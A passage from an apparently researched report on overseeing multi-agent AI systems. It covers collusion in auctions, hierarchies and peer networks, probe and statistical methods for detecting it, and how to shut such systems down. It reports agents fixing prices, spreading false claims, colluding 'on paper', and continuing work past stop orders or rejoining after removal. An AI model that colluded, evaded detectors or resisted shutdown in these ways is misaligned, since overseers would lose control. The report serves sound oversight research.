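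Finally, the auction may have chosen the wrong agent, such as an overconfident bidder. An overseer could test this by rerunning the task with the runner-up, provided its owner agrees. If the runner-up usually succeeds, the overseer should change how the auction evaluates bids and also deal with the agent that failed.

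## Where is collusion between agents most likely, and where is it easiest to detect?

Collusion is probably most likely in an auction, because bidders profit directly from high prices. Auctions also give an overseer the best statistical evidence, since a program can compare every bid with costs and earlier bids. Among peers, collusion is hard to distinguish from ordinary teamwork. An orchestrator makes side deals between subagents harder, but it can do a lot of damage if it joins one. No experiment has compared all three structures, so this ranking combines separate studies of markets, committees and teams.

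### Collusion, cooperation and coincidence

An overseer can't tell from votes alone whether agents colluded. Suppose three of the five agents in the merger team vote against buying the rival. If they compared evidence and agreed, they cooperated. If they are copies of one model and all misread the same chart, their agreement is a coincidence. If they agreed to reject the deal because that would finish the job sooner, they colluded.

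*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) says that a group colludes if its members have communicated and each then takes an action that harms other agents or outsiders. The operator decides what counts as harm, because it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences of their own. Observing each other's past actions counts as communication, so sellers can collude by following each other's posted prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) calls this tacit collusion, as opposed to overt collusion, in which sellers state their intent and agree to cooperate.

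Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the communication caused the harmful action, but they drop this condition because a monitor usually can't rerun the system to test it. An overseer who can replay runs could delete the messages between the three agents and see whether they still vote to reject the deal. If they do, coincidence is a better explanation than collusion.

Agents that make the same choices may hurt themselves. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward, so they had not colluded successfully.

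### The typical form in each structure

In a hierarchy, collusion is typically between a worker and whoever checks its work, as in Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor. Rose and colleagues tested a similar case, with two agents that judged each other's work. A bug cut the agents' messages short, so neither could verify what the other had done. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, but acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

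Bidders in an auction collude by keeping prices high, and the second-price rule makes this easy. In the earlier example, an agent whose cost was 6 agreed to bid 9, which raised the winner's payment to 9. The losing agent gives up nothing by helping. It also can't profit by breaking the deal, because to win it would have to bid below the winner's 4, which is less than its own cost.

If the auctioneer paid the winner its own bid, the cheapest agent would have to bid almost 9 to get the same payment, and its partner could undercut it by bidding 8. The rule that removes an individual agent's reason to lie therefore also makes it safer for agents to collude.

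In a peer network, a subgroup can collude to steer a joint decision. If two of five agents voting on a merger secretly want to reject it, they need only one more vote for a majority. They can argue for rejection as if each had reached that view independently, and a third agent may take their agreement as evidence that rejection is right.

### AI sellers that keep prices high

Economists often study price collusion with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of similar products set prices and customers favor the cheaper ones. Competition should push prices down toward cost. Anthropic ran this game in August 2026 with three to eight agents. Each agent had the same wholesale price and the goal of maximizing its own profit.

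When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because honest competition between sellers with identical costs would also produce similar prices, though lower ones. Anthropic doesn't say how far its agents' prices were above that competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, therefore check both whether prices converge and whether they are above the competitive level.

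#### From simple learning programs to language models

Much simpler pricing programs can collude too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best. The programs consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a while, then gradually returned to the high price.

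Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models also reach high prices without instructions to collude, and that small changes in the prompt can change those prices substantially. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents in that experiment tended to charge more after competitors had charged more, and avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

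Later studies found similar behavior in other markets:

- In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms running GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The leading firms held back output, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark.
- *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI firms divided up several markets without messaging each other. It also describes platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so an auctioneer can be part of the problem.
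- A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. The prompts gave maximizing profit as the only goal, which may have encouraged this.

#### When a high price lasts

The fear of retaliation can keep a price high without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 14 once, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Let *δ* be how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with profit now, from 0 to almost 1. Then:

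- Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − *δ*).
- Undercutting is worth 14 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

The high price lasts if *δ* is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or 0.5. Both sellers must be at least this patient, because either one can start the price war. They must also be able to see each other's prices, or a cut might go unpunished.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximize profit:

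| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
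| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results suggest that an auctioneer should invite at least five bidders and hide their past bids from each other, while still letting the overseer see everything. Using models of different sizes didn't help prevent collusion, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Anthropic's agents matched prices in groups of three to eight, but there is no figure for how high those prices were, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about five sellers.

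### Measuring whether a subgroup gained

Prices reveal little about collusion in a team that works toward a shared goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how far a team's result fell short and whether one subgroup did better than the rest. It used tasks with a known scoring formula, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients through hospitals.

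Let *F* be the team's score, **x**\* the choices that give the best score, and **x̃** the choices the team makes when some members form a coalition. The coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

*F*(**x**\*) − *F*(**x̃**) ≥ Δ

In practice, the best score may be unknown, so the comparison can use what the same team achieves without collusion. If the team normally scores 50 and now scores 42, the shortfall is 8. But an honest mistake could also cost 8 points, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculated each agent's regret, meaning how many more points it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

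coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If two suspects have an average regret of 1 and the other three agents average 4, the suspects' advantage is 3, meaning they benefited from a result that was bad for the others.

#### What a private channel changed

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would collude without being asked. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and did not suggest misusing it. They compared these runs with runs that had only a public channel, and with runs in which they told the pair to maximize its own joint reward. A language model also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

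| Result across 19 models | Private channel only | Told to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage | 11 models | 15 models |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 models | 15 models |

The gains in 11 of the 19 models are weak evidence, because any gain above zero counted and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. The average gain in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant gain over 50 pairs of runs, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked it for this larger test because its first result was high.

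The average rating rose reliably, by 0.51, but it isn't clear that the agents were doing anything wrong. In one example, an agent privately tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might.

The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who reads only messages may flag a plan that came to nothing, while one who looks only at results may miss a plan that the agents are about to carry out.

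#### Stars, complete networks and powerful agents

Nakamura and colleagues also varied how the agents were connected. In a complete network, every agent can message every other, as in a peer network. In a star, messages pass through one central agent, as in a small hierarchy. They tested these, a path, in which agents form a line, and three kinds of random network. The complete network produced better team results and was less susceptible to collusion when two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude.

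In another test, colluders tried to persuade the others to take worse tasks by presenting those tasks as good for them. The figures below show the coalition's average regret, so a fall means the trick worked:

| Model | Star, before and after | Complete network, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.6 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 → 4.8 | 4.3 → 4.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1 → 5.3 | 4.9 → 2.7 |

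The trick helped colluders in the star network with all three models, but in the complete network with only one. Agents that can all talk to each other may be harder to mislead. However, each figure comes from only five random set-ups, and the agent at the center of the star had no power to assign tasks or check work. The test is better evidence about the effects of who can talk to whom than about orchestrators.

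When each colluder spread a different false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week, belief often stayed low in both the star and the complete network. Any agent was at most two steps from someone who could contradict the claim. Colluders were more effective when several of them made the same claim about the same agent. Belief then rose roughly in proportion to their number in most networks.

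How much agents gained from colluding depended heavily on their powers. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the supplies that every department needed. Coalitions that included it could benefit themselves while the hospitals' overall result stayed about as good as usual. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed to gain. An orchestrator controls even more, so collusion that involves it could benefit the colluders most and be the hardest to notice from the team's results.

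Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and post any secret plans on the public board, which cut the coalition's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 pairs of runs. This works only if the overseer knows the channel exists.

The regret method also assumes that the overseer knows which agents to suspect. A team of *n* agents could form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 different groups of two or more, which is 26 for five agents and about 35 trillion for 45. The overseer also needs a formula for the score, which exists for scheduling meetings but not for judging a merger.

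### Detecting collusion from inside the models

Agents that collude may never say so in their messages. Rose and colleagues therefore developed HELIOS, a method that looks at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. It uses a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to recognize a pattern in those numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Record each agent's activations during the discussion.
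2. Find the direction, *d*, that best separates the activations of known colluders from those of honest agents.
3. Give each agent *j* a score, *s*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ · *d*, which measures how far its activations *z*ⱼ lie in that direction.
4. Combine the scores into one number for the group, and raise an alarm if it is above a threshold.

Rose and colleagues tried several ways to combine the scores. One uses the highest score alone. Another, for a group of four with two suspected colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.8, 2.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the first method gives 2.8 and the second gives 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4. No method was best for every model and task.

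They tested HELIOS on NARCBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose. Its main part has 50 committee decisions in which two of four agents may have secret orders to push for the worse option. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

HELIOS scored 1.00 on the committees with all four models tested. The best method for each model also scored at least 0.99 on blackjack games in which one agent secretly signaled to another. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples to learn from, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

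Detection results were worse on six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups. When agents approved each other's unverified work without being told to collude, the best of five methods scored 0.73 and three were no better than guessing.

### What the probes were really detecting

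In NARCBench, every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, even if it couldn't detect whether an agent had decided to follow them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. Their benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

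The probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of ordinary agents.

They then trained a better probe by including refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly until they removed the instructions and private messages from the text that the model processed. The table shows how this and other corrections changed the AUROC:

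| Detector | Usual test | Score | Corrected test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | After the vote | 0.97 | Before the vote | 0.67 |
| AcMAS | Colluders against ordinary agents | 0.93 | Colluders against refusers | 0.57 |
| Improved probe | Instructions present | 1.00 | Instructions removed | 0.61 |

Successful collusion is easier to detect after the vote because the vote itself reveals it. A rule that only checked whether agents voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote but couldn't detect anything before it. A detector that works only after the decision can help an investigation, but it can't prevent a bad decision.

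Mohsin and Rahman's third correction concerns comparisons between probes and monitors that read messages. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best monitor of public positions they could build caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the improved probe. Most of this gap exists because the public discussion contained so little evidence and the probe could pick up the secret instructions. The silent attempts mostly failed, though, and made up only 19% of successful attempts.

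#### Can a probe detect the decision itself?

Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to collude. Some did and others refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups couldn't rely on the instructions, because both groups had received them. It still scored 0.73 after the instructions were removed, so activations contain some information about the decision. But the best version of the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

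They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. The improved probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but its alarm threshold no longer worked, flagging every colluding group and 21% to 28% of honest ones. The probe trained on decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

A probe that recognizes instructions is therefore still useful when the overseer can't see them, for example if an attacker has hidden them in a document that an agent reads. A company that writes all of its agents' prompts can check the prompts directly. None of these results shows that probes reliably catch agents that start colluding on their own.

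Where agents discuss their plans openly, simpler tools may work better than probes. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on cases recorded by Shi and colleagues, in which agents colluded without being told to. The probe did no better than guessing, while a classifier that counted words scored 0.89. Rose and colleagues had recreated one of Shi and colleagues' set-ups and found that agents mentioned collusion in only 2 of 229 cases. But Rose and colleagues searched the agents' justifications and reflections, whereas Mohsin and Rahman's classifier had access to the channel where agents talked to each other. An overseer should find out where agents discuss their work before deciding that their messages are uninformative.

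### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of colluding groups and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 groups collude, it flags 90 colluding groups and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

More generally, if a share *b* of groups collude and the detector catches a share *r* of them while flagging a share *f* of honest groups, the proportion of correct alarms is

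*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same calculation makes the published results easier to compare. The last column assumes that 1% of groups collude:

| Detector | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| HELIOS on unfamiliar tasks | 38% | 1% | 28% |
| Probe trained on decisions | 45% | 1% | 31% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 71% |
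| Improved probe, instructions present | 86% | 1% | 46% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 88% |

A stricter threshold makes alarms much more reliable but misses more collusion. An overseer could instead follow up each alarm with a second check. If the second check had the same 90% and 5% rates as the example and erred independently, about 77% of the groups flagged by both would be colluding, and together the checks would catch 81% of collusion. Two probes that respond to the same instructions wouldn't be independent, so a better second check might examine prices or votes.

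Alarms are also more reliable where collusion is common. If 10% of groups collude, two thirds of the alarms in the original example are correct. An alarm in an auction with three patient bidders therefore deserves more weight than the same alarm in a team whose members have nothing to gain by colluding.

Another problem is that repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 40% chance of flagging an honest group at least once in ten independent checks. Rose and colleagues propose keeping a running total of evidence that starts at 1. Each check multiplies the total by a number that averages at most 1 when the group is honest. If the alarm sounds only when the total reaches 100, the chance of falsely accusing an honest group is at most 1%, however many checks there are. They haven't yet tested this on a large scale.

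### What a detector has to work with

| Structure | Best evidence of collusion | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Bids, prices and costs over many auctions | Similar models make similar bids |
| Orchestrator hierarchy | Approvals compared with the quality of the work | The worker is good, or the checker has missed a mistake |
| Peer network | Private messages, and changes of position before a vote | The agents persuaded each other honestly |

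Activations are available in any structure, but only to someone who can run the models and inspect their internal calculations. A company that rents models through an online service usually can't do this. In an open auction, the bidders may belong to many owners who won't let the auctioneer inspect their models, so statistical tests are especially important there.

#### Screens for bid-rigging

Economists were looking for cartels in bidding records long before AI agents took part in auctions. Rose and colleagues cite a well-known example, Bajari and Ye's *Deciding between Competition and Collusion* (2003). Its premise is that competitors' bids should vary independently once an investigator has accounted for differences in cost. If two bidders' unexplained highs and lows keep coinciding, they may be sharing information.

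Other screens look for bids that are unusually close together, prices that stay high when costs fall, or a price cut followed by retaliation and a gradual recovery. Agrawal and colleagues use the spread of sellers' asking prices as a screen, treating a smaller spread as a sign of closer alignment. They also use a language model to look for signs of cooperation in the sellers' reasoning.

A screen can also test for bidders taking turns. If four agents are equally likely to win each of 12 auctions, the chance that they win in a perfectly repeating order is about 1 in 700,000. But an agent that is busy with its last job may bid high until it has finished, which would produce the same pattern without collusion. A screen can therefore show where to investigate, but it can't prove an agreement.

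Screens for collusion are less reliable with AI bidders because copies of one model may estimate costs the same way, with the same mistakes. Their bids would then rise and fall together even if the agents had no contact. An overseer who controls the agents can test for this by rerunning each one without access to the others' messages or past bids. If the bids stay just as close and just as high, the model or its instructions are a more likely explanation than an agreement. If prices fall, the agents were probably responding to each other.

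#### Checking approvals and votes

In a hierarchy, the overseer can compare what a supervisor approves with what an independent checker finds. A simple test is to plant known errors in a worker's output. If an honest supervisor has a three-in-four chance of catching each error, independent of the others, it would miss five in a row only about once in 1,000 times. The overseer should also plant the same errors in other workers' output to see whether the supervisor misses them everywhere, which means it has a blind spot, or only for a particular worker, which may mean the two are colluding.

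The orchestrator's own trace can help detect collusion but isn't conclusive, since a colluding orchestrator may leave the deal out of its reports. Restricting subagents to a single channel to the orchestrator leaves them fewer places to make side deals, but it also gives the orchestrator more control over what they learn.

Peer networks don't usually produce prices or formal approvals that an overseer can check. The overseer can instead ask each agent for its view and evidence before the discussion starts, then compare them with its vote. If the contracts agent privately reported no serious lawsuits but later voted against the merger because of "legal risk", the overseer should look for the reason it changed its position. A new document would be a good reason, but a private conversation with another agent that wanted the same result would justify a closer look.

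## Which structure is easiest to shut down?

An orchestrator hierarchy is probably the easiest structure to shut down, provided one company runs all the agents and the stop order can reach them without going through the orchestrator. In an auction, an overseer can halt new awards at once, but contractors may keep working on tasks they have already won. A peer network has no central point to send the order to, so it has to reach every agent. Nobody appears to have timed a shutdown in all three structures, so this ranking is based on how they work and on some arithmetic.

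### The four parts of a shutdown

Suppose the company learns that the contracts agent in its merger team has been emailing the rival's customers to ask about their plans, which could reveal the secret takeover. To shut the team down, the company has to stop new assignments, stop work in progress, withdraw the agents' credentials (the passwords and access keys for email, files and other services), and undo whatever effects it can.

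| | Orchestrator hierarchy | Auction | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assignments | Stop the orchestrator | Close the bidding, and forbid subcontracting | Freeze the shared task list, and tell every agent |
| Work in progress | Stop each subagent and any program it started | Stop each contractor, or ask its owner to | Stop each peer and any program it started |
| Credentials | Withdraw every agent's keys | Withdraw the keys the buyer issued | Withdraw every agent's keys |
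| Effects | Use the orchestrator's trace to find who did what | Apply the contracts' cancellation terms | Search every agent's trace |

The hierarchy's advantage is mostly in the first row. Only the orchestrator gives out work, so stopping it ends new assignments. In the other two structures, closing the auction or freezing the task list may not end them, because a contractor that has won a task can auction off parts of it and a peer can ask another peer for help. Stopping work in progress takes about the same effort in all three structures, because someone or something has to stop each agent. Whether the buyer can revoke credentials depends on who issued them. If the contracts agent belongs to an outside law firm, the buyer can block the agent's access to the buyer's files but can't close the firm's email account.

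Effects are easier to undo if the company delays them, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. In a report for the Australian government, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, recommends giving human reviewers the authority to roll back these delayed actions as well as to stop an agent (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

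The order of the steps matters too, because if the company stops the agents before clearing the task queue, the queue may start them again. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) describes a sequence from Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti: revoke the whole tree's authority, cancel the top agent, cancel the agents below it, block late changes to stored data, and collect evidence that everything has ended.

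### Why subagents can outlive their orchestrator

An orchestrator and its subagents often run as separate programs, sometimes on separate machines, so ending the orchestrator's program doesn't automatically end the others. A subagent halfway through a task goes on calling its model and tools, and may detect that the orchestrator has stopped only when it tries to report back. Reid and colleagues warn that such subagents can keep running with nobody overseeing them.

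The same thing can happen one level down. If the accounts agent has started a program that downloads the rival's filings, the download may continue after the agent stops. AI in Testing Daily therefore tells software testers not to trust a screen that reads "cancelled". The message may mean only that the system accepted the request, while subagents and background programs carry on spending money and changing files.

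Reid and colleagues recommend three safeguards. An orchestrator that shuts down should signal its subagents to do the same (recursive shutdown). Every agent should shut itself down after a set time. The platform should cap the number of subagents and the resources they can use, to limit the damage from any that the first two safeguards fail to stop.

Recursive shutdown requires the orchestrator to be running and working correctly. An orchestrator that has crashed can't send the signal, and one that an attacker controls may not send it either. Deeper trees have more places where the signal can get lost. If an orchestrator has ten managers with ten workers each, one manager that crashes before passing on the order leaves ten workers running. A safer design is for the platform that launches the agents to keep its own list of them and signal each one directly.

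Even then, an agent may have sent a change just before it stopped. The valuation agent's last request could overwrite the draft report a minute after the shutdown. Engineers deal with this by fencing, in which the storage system, or a gatekeeper in front of it, rejects changes from any cancelled task. Fencing works even against an agent that never received the stop order. AI in Testing Daily reports that SoundGate, a gatekeeper of this kind by Sajjad Khan, adds only about one millisecond to each change.

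### Credentials that expire by themselves

An overseer that can't find every agent can still limit how long they remain able to act. Suppose each agent's access key works for 15 minutes and the agent must then ask for a new one. Once the issuer stops renewing keys, every agent loses access within 15 minutes, including those the overseer doesn't know about. If *d* is the delay before the issuer stops renewing, *L* is the lifetime of a key, and *a* is the longest action that an agent can begin with a valid key and finish after it expires, then

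time to a full stop ≤ *d* + *L* + *a*

With a one-minute delay, 15-minute keys and actions of up to five minutes, shutdown takes at most 21 minutes. Some agents will lose access much sooner because their keys were already old. But the team hasn't fully stopped until the last key expires, and in a large team at least one key is usually almost new. If 45 agents renew at random times, the last key expires after an average of 14.7 minutes (15 × 45/46).

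Shorter key lifetimes make the team faster to stop but give the issuer more work. A team of 1,000 agents with 15-minute keys makes 4,000 renewals an hour, and with one-minute keys it makes 60,000. Shorter lifetimes also make the team more fragile, because all the agents stop if the issuer breaks down for longer than a key lasts.

Expiry has limits as a way of stopping agents:

- An agent that loses its email key can still think, run up costs and work on files it has already copied. Withdrawing access to the AI model itself prevents most of this. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, every request to the model passed through one gateway, so closing it would have cut off all 1,000 agents.
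- An agent that can issue keys to itself or to others can escape the limit, so only the overseer's system should issue them.
- The services that agents use have to check permission at every important action.

Reid and colleagues give an example of what happens without that last check. A company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The company makes this change correctly, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

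### Trading halts and unfinished contracts

An auctioneer can stop new assignments faster than anyone else, because every transfer of a task requires an award. It can also automate the stop with a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges have used such rules for decades. In the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US stocks temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value, according to Reid and colleagues.

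The main argument for an automatic rule is that it acts faster than a person. If two faulty agents start reselling a task to each other once a second, a person who takes ten minutes to respond will find 600 contracts. A rule that halts trading after 50 awards in an hour would stop them in under a minute. The supervised market that Tomašev and colleagues proposed includes automatic halts for similar reasons.

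A total halt is excessive for a small problem, so Reid and colleagues suggest a tiered response. The platform would first limit how often agents can act, then slow them further, and pause everything only if the trouble continues. Like Tomašev and colleagues, they would keep the thresholds secret. They also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give people and other agents more time to respond. These measures also slow honest trading, and an overseer has to choose the thresholds without much experience of normal trading between agents.

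#### Contracts under way

A trading halt doesn't stop the contractor that won the accounts task yesterday, or any subcontractors, whose names the buyer may not know. A stop order therefore has to follow the chain of contracts, with each contractor passing it to the agents it hired. This has the same weakness as recursive shutdown, and different companies may own the agents.

Deposits are meant to encourage good work, but they can make matters worse by giving an agent a reason to ignore a stop order. Agent B in the earlier auction had a cost of 5, put down a deposit of 5 and charged 6.76, which let it break even on average. Halfway through the job, it has spent 2.5. If it obeys a stop order at that point and the contract counts unfinished work as failure, it loses the 2.5 plus its deposit, or 7.5 in total. If it ignores the order and finishes, it still breaks even on average.

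A better contract would return the deposit after a stop order and pay only for work done before the order. The agent would then lose no money by obeying, but would waste money by continuing to work. The buyer would bear the cost of the interruption, which seems fair when the buyer ordered it.

Completed deals are harder to reverse than unfinished work is to stop. Once an agent has agreed to buy something, the seller may ship goods or hire others, and the buyer can't reverse that alone. Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators for disputes and setting a clearance period, during which either side can cancel a deal before it becomes final. Arbitration works at human speed, so a market in which agents make thousands of deals an hour could produce more disputes than arbitrators can settle.

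### How a stop order spreads among peers

If an overseer has a complete list of the peers, it can send the stop order to all of them at once. A large network may have no such list, in which case the agents have to pass the order to one another. A common method is gossip, in which every agent that has received a message forwards it to another randomly chosen agent in each round.

In a network of 1,000 agents, this takes about 17 rounds:

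1. At first almost every message reaches an agent that hasn't heard, so the number of informed agents roughly doubles each round. Ten doublings turn one agent into 1,024, so this phase takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10, rounds.
2. Near the end, most messages go to agents that already know. With almost 1,000 messages going out at random, each remaining agent still has about a 37% chance of receiving none. Reaching the last few takes about ln 1,000, or 7, more rounds.

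A shutdown order takes about nine rounds of gossip to reach 45 agents. Gossip scales well, because if a round takes ten seconds, the order reaches 1,000 agents in about three minutes. But an agent that reads its messages only between tasks could miss many rounds during a long calculation.

Each agent should also stop its own work immediately but keep forwarding the order for a fixed number of rounds. If agents shut down completely after forwarding the order once, only one agent at a time would be passing it on, and it would stop spreading as soon as it reached an agent that had already shut down. In a network of 1,000 agents, the order would reach only about 40 on average.

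The agents also need a way to verify the shutdown order, such as a digital signature that only the overseer can produce. Otherwise any peer, or any outsider who got into the network, could halt the whole team.

#### When agents have to obey

Receiving an order isn't the same as obeying it. If each of 45 agents independently stops with 99% probability, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. The figures for other team sizes are:

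| Chance that each agent stops | 5 agents | 45 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 64% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 96% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.6% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to subagents and contractors if the shutdown depends on their cooperation. Repeating the order helps if missing it once doesn't make an agent more likely to miss it again, as with a randomly lost message. An agent that stops 99% of the time after one order would then stop 99.99% of the time after two.

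But copies of one model may fail to stop for the same reason. In the extreme case, all 45 agents always make the same choice, so they all stop 99% of the time and all carry on the other 1%. That is a higher chance of a complete stop than 64%, but each failure leaves 45 agents running instead of one or two. An overseer should therefore have a way to stop agents without their agreement, such as ending their programs from outside or closing a gateway they all depend on.

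### Can a system survive failures and still stop?

Engineers usually want a system to keep working when part of it fails, so they design it to save copies of unfinished work, keep spare parts ready and replace whatever breaks. If the system can't distinguish an agent that the overseer has stopped from one that has crashed, it replaces the agent and carries on.

PANDA, released in September 2026, is a good example. Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, describe a design for connecting thousands of agents under different management, which form small teams for each task. A team can take the form of a star with an orchestrator, a chain in which each agent passes work to the next, or a mesh of peers. Each form has its own way of recovering:

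- **Star:** The orchestrator can save its plan and finished work with another agent. If the orchestrator fails, that agent notices, and a new orchestrator continues from the saved point.
- **Chain:** Each agent keeps a copy of what it passed on until the next agent has finished. If the next agent fails first, the work goes to a replacement.
- **Mesh:** Every agent has the full plan, so the others drop the failed agent or find a substitute.

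To detect failures, each agent regularly contacts another. If it gets no answer, it asks several others to try, and if they fail too, the network removes the silent agent. This can remove a working agent by mistake, so an agent that learns it was removed announces itself again, which cancels the removal. That is sensible when a slow connection caused the silence, but it would also let an agent return after an overseer had removed it on purpose.

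Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, and made at least one agent crash during every task. All three forms of PANDA completed every task. Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents completed none. PANDA is clearly better for a user who wants answers. But an overseer could stop Magentic-One by crashing one agent, whereas in PANDA the task would move to another agent and continue.

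Laws and Nita-Rotaru describe no command that lets an operator end a task permanently. They checked a formal model of the system by computer and confirmed that every task eventually completes or fails, but none of the properties they checked guarantees that a stopped task stays stopped.

#### Telling a stop from a crash

PANDA already contains part of a solution. When a chain reissues work, it gives the new version a higher generation number, and agents end any version with a lower number so that two copies of the same work don't run at once. A designer could add a signed stop order that outranks every generation. Agents would keep the order on record for as long as any saved copy of the task might exist, and refuse to resume any task it covers. Other crashed tasks would still recover as before.

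A stop order can't reach an agent that has lost its connection to the overseer, and the agent can't know whether anyone has issued one. If it keeps working, the overseer can't stop it, but if it halts, the system is less resilient. One compromise is to give agents permission that expires unless it is renewed. If permission lasts 15 minutes, agents can work through any break in contact that ends before their permission expires, and the overseer knows that they will stop soon after renewals end.

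The issuer of permissions then becomes the part whose failure stops everything, so a designer might want several. Suppose there are three issuers, and agents need renewals from some number of them:

| Renewals needed | Issuers that can fail without stopping the agents | Issuers that must withhold renewal to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2 | 3 |
| Two of three | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

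In every row, the number in the last column is one more than the number in the middle. The agents can't tell a refusal from a failure, so if they can survive the loss of *f* issuers, an overseer needs *f* + 1 issuers to refuse in order to stop them. Making the agents more resilient therefore also makes them harder to shut down.

A single company can manage the tension between shutdown and resilience because it can order all three issuers to refuse at once. PANDA could then be shut down reliably and keep almost all of its resilience. The agents could still lose any worker or orchestrator without losing the task, and would lose only the ability to outlast a long absence of the overseer. The problem is much harder if the issuers belong to different companies or if an attacker controls some of them.

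### Three agents with conflicting orders

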